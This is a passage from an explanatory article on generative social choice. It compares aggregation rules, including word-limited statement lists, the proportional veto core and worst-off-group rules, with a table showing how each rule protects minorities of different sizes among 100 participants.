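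The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that a coalition's share of the words matches its share of the participants. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would mislead readers, so the nine should have 90% of the words.

This gives even a small coalition a share of the statement. With 100 participants and 200 words, the five dissenters can claim ten words and a lone dissenter two, which is hardly enough to state an objection.

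Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and on the views of 41 people about Bowling Green. On all four datasets, the statements it assigned to people scored higher on average than those assigned by any of four simpler methods, although two of the 16 differences could easily be due to chance. A language model gave all the scores. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends Moulin's veto core to short lists as well, which could suit organisers who have rankings instead of ratings.

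### What each rule guarantees

The table compares the rules for 100 participants, assuming accurate data and, for the veto core, no allowance $\epsilon$.

| Rule | One person | Five people who agree | Sixty people who agree | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off participant | The lowest score is as high as any candidate allows | The same, with nothing extra for numbers | The same | Comparable approval scores for everyone |
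| Worst-off group | Nothing, unless alone in a group | Protection only if they form a group | No more than any other group | Approval rates and a partition |
| Proportional veto core | Can block their worst 1% of alternatives | Can block their shared worst 5% | Can block their shared worst 60% | Rankings or comparisons, and an accepted source of alternatives |
| Mean-split scores | No fixed guarantee | No fixed guarantee; more weight if many statements set them apart | No fixed guarantee | Yes-or-no votes on many relevant statements |
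| Short list of five statements | Nothing | Nothing | At least 41 get a statement at the level they agree on | Written opinions, predicted ratings and a model that writes to order |
| Short list of 200 words | A claim to 2 words | A claim to 10 words | A claim to 120 words | The same, plus a word limit |

The two worst-off rules can protect a small minority more strongly than its size would justify. The veto core and the short lists give every participant an equal share of power, so they avoid the objection that ten people count for as much as sixty. But equal shares may give a very small minority too little power to change anything. Neither approach can give the five dissenters both strict proportionality and a secure veto over a statement they detest.

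Organisers can also combine the rules. Chooi and colleagues suggest picking the statement in the core with the highest Borda score, which is S1 in the 100-participant example. Applying the worst-off-group rule within the core would select S2 instead. Restricting the choice to the core would stop a few people from forcing S3 on the 85 who like it least, and the worst-off-group rule would still protect C. But someone would again have to define the groups.
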